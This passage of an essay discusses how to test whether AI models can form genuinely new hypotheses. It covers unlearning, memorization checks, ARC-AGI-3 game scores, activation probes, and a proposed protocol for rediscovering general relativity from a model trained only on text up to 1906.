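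*Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) instead trains a model to unlearn an algorithm, then tests whether it can rediscover the algorithm with different levels of hints. Varying the hints is a good idea for any of these tests, because it shows how much help a system needs. But unlearning may only make an idea harder to retrieve, without removing it. The model was also trained on thousands of programs and explanations shaped by the algorithm, and it isn't clear that unlearning can remove all their traces.

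*FIRE-Bench* (2026) asks AI agents to rediscover published findings and checks for memorization by comparing their performance on findings from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. At the same level of difficulty, the agents did not do systematically better on the older findings. This is some evidence against memorization, but the samples were small and the cutoff dates approximate.

Testing a system on new problems avoids the difficulty of making it forget what it has learned, but the problems may not require a new hypothesis. The Russian-language news report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Each would take a leading expert most of a day. Internet access made little difference to the scores. But the problems tested known methods, so the model needed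 to choose and apply theories it already had.

### Games with unexplained rules

A game invented for a test can be new to the system and simple enough for a computer to score. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles, consists of such games, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, see what changes on the screen, and work out the rules and the goal. It then has to win in few moves by human standards.

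According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that sends the game's screens to the model and the model's moves to the game. It scored 99.9% with another harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its input.

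The test does well on all four requirements. The rules of the hidden games are absent from training, the prompt doesn't explain them, and a player can't win by matching words. Later levels also present new cases of rules from earlier levels. These results are much better evidence of hypothesis formation than anything from a vintage model so far.

Suppose a game has five buttons, and each has one of 20 possible effects, such as moving a block left or changing its colour. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sets of rules, but pressing each button once is enough to identify the right set. The player never needs more than a list of 20 effects. If a button's effect depends on the last two buttons pressed, each button has 25 situations to test instead of one, and finding the pattern takes more thought. Even then, the player builds the rule from familiar parts such as buttons, blocks and order.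 In Perfors's terms, solving the game is evidence that the player made explicit a rule that was already in its latent space.

A system trained on many other games may also have learned a prior that covers the new ones, just as a network trained on enough slopes can handle a slope it has never seen. The score doesn't distinguish such a system from one that invents a rule of an unfamiliar type. One test would be to sort the hidden games by how much their rules differ from those of any known game and see whether success falls as the difference grows.

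The same model scored 37 points higher with a harness that gave it better ways to manage its input, so the difference can't be due to new knowledge in its weights. A system may form a good hypothesis about a game and then lose track of it among thousands of old screens. In practice the combination of model and harness matters, but a test of the model should hold the harness fixed.

A player can also win by learning which moves work without learning why. The testers could check for this by pausing the game, asking the system to predict the result of a move it has never tried, and then making the move.

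### Looking for a theory inside the network

Predictions help to show that a model has formed a hypothesis and not merely produced the words for it, and the network's internal activations might help too. A probe is a small program trained to read some quantity from these activations. If a vintage model had formed general relativity, its activations might contain something that represents gravity's effect on time, whether the question is about clocks, starlight or orbits.

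A probe can easily appear to detect something the model doesn't represent. TypewriterLM represents each token with 4,096 numbers at each layer. A probe with one adjustable weight per number can usually fit any set of 1,000 labels perfectly, including random ones. So the probe has to work on examples it wasn't trained on, and it should predict the real quantity much better than a made-up one of similar complexity.

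A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, a researcher can change that part of the activations and see how the answers change. If the same strengthening of "gravity" makes the model predict slower clocks in one question and more bending of starlight in another, the model probably connects the two effects. If each question requires a different change, the model may have learned only a set of unrelated statements.

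In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet. A network that had represented Newton's law should have needed very few examples to do this well. But the transformer's force predictions were poor, and a formula fitted to them looked nothing like Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned shortcuts suited to predicting orbits.

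I think this is the most relevant warning for an Einstein test, because good predictions of orbits were not enough to show that the network had a law of gravity. The negative result isn't conclusive, since a network might represent a law in a form that a little further training doesn't reveal. But it shows why a test should check several different consequences of a theory. Finding an unknown theory by probing is harder still, because the researcher has to know which quantity to look for. Probes are therefore better for checking a theory that the system has already proposed.

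### A protocol for general relativity

One test could combine these pieces. The training cutoff should be the end of 1906, the year before Einstein published the equivalence of gravity and acceleration. The model would then have special relativity and Mercury's unexplained precession of 43 arcseconds per century. The training text should include German, the language of much of the important physics, and the designers should date each volume rather than each series. Any later training should use only text from the period, with no modern model as judge.

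To measure leakage, the designers can plant 100 invented facts in the training text, each in a single passage, and later ask the model about them. Suppose it recalls 20. Questioning the model would then have roughly a 20% chance of detecting a leaked passage about relativity, and would miss all of 13 such passages about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). If the model later succeeds, the designers should search the training text for the passages closest to its answer. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) notes that leaked test material can reappear as paraphrases or in another language, so searching for exact English phrases won't be enough.

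The designers also need matched models. One should have the same design and the same kinds of source but a cutoff of 1930, so that it has read about general relativity. A modern twin trained on web text would show how much the quality of the old text holds both back. The comparison with the 1930 model matters most:

| Model without the theory | Model with the theory | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Both models may be too weak, so the test is uninformative |
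| Fails | Passes | The design can represent the theory, but the model did not form it |
| Passes | Passes | The model may have formed the theory, if there was no leak |
| Passes | Fails | The grading or the leakage check is suspect |

The prompt should be the same for every model and use the language of 1906. It could describe twenty unsolved problems in physics and astronomy and ask for the best explanation of any of them. One would be Mercury's orbit, and another could be the Moon's irregular motion, which was later explained by changes in the Earth's rotation without a new theory of gravity. The prompt should not list assumptions or suggest that any problems are connected. If no model succeeds, the testers can add hints one at a time and record how many each model needs.

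Fresh cases have to separate general relativity from rivals that were available in 1906. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall had proposed that gravity falls off with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2, which accounts for Mercury. A vintage model could simply repeat this. For each orbit, the two theories predict an extra shift, in radians, of

- general relativity: 6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)]
- Hall's law: π × 0.00000016

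where G is the gravitational constant, M is the mass of the star, c is the speed of light, a is half the length of the orbit and e measures how stretched the orbit is. Hall's shift is the same for every orbit, while Einstein's depends on the star and the distance. In arcseconds per century, they give

| Case | General relativity | Hall's law |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 8.6 | 17 |
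| A planet on Mercury's orbit around a star of twice the Sun's mass | 122 | 61 |

The last case is imaginary, so no book is likely to contain the answer. The testers should also ask about something other than orbits. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) mentions that starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as a Newtonian estimate predicts. They could also ask how fast clocks run on a mountain. The model can have a calculator, since the test isn't about arithmetic.

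Independent graders should mark the written theories without knowing which model produced them. The organizers should also check whether the grades are too harsh or too lenient. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* reports that physicists reviewed 250 answers that AI models had supposedly got wrong on physics tests and found only 12 real physics errors. Graders are more likely to be too lenient here, because someone who knows general relativity may read it into a vague remark about space and gravity. To test for this, the organizers can mix in essays by physicists of the time who had the wrong theory and see how often the graders pass them.

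If each model gets 1,000 attempts and the graders wrongly pass 1% of the failures, they will report about ten discoveries for each model even if there were none. A program should therefore mark the numerical cases separately, with a tolerance of, say, 5%, and an attempt should count as a success only if it passes both the graders and the program. A grader may wrongly pass an essay that happens to mention curved space, but such an essay is unlikely to contain the numbers 8.6 and 122.
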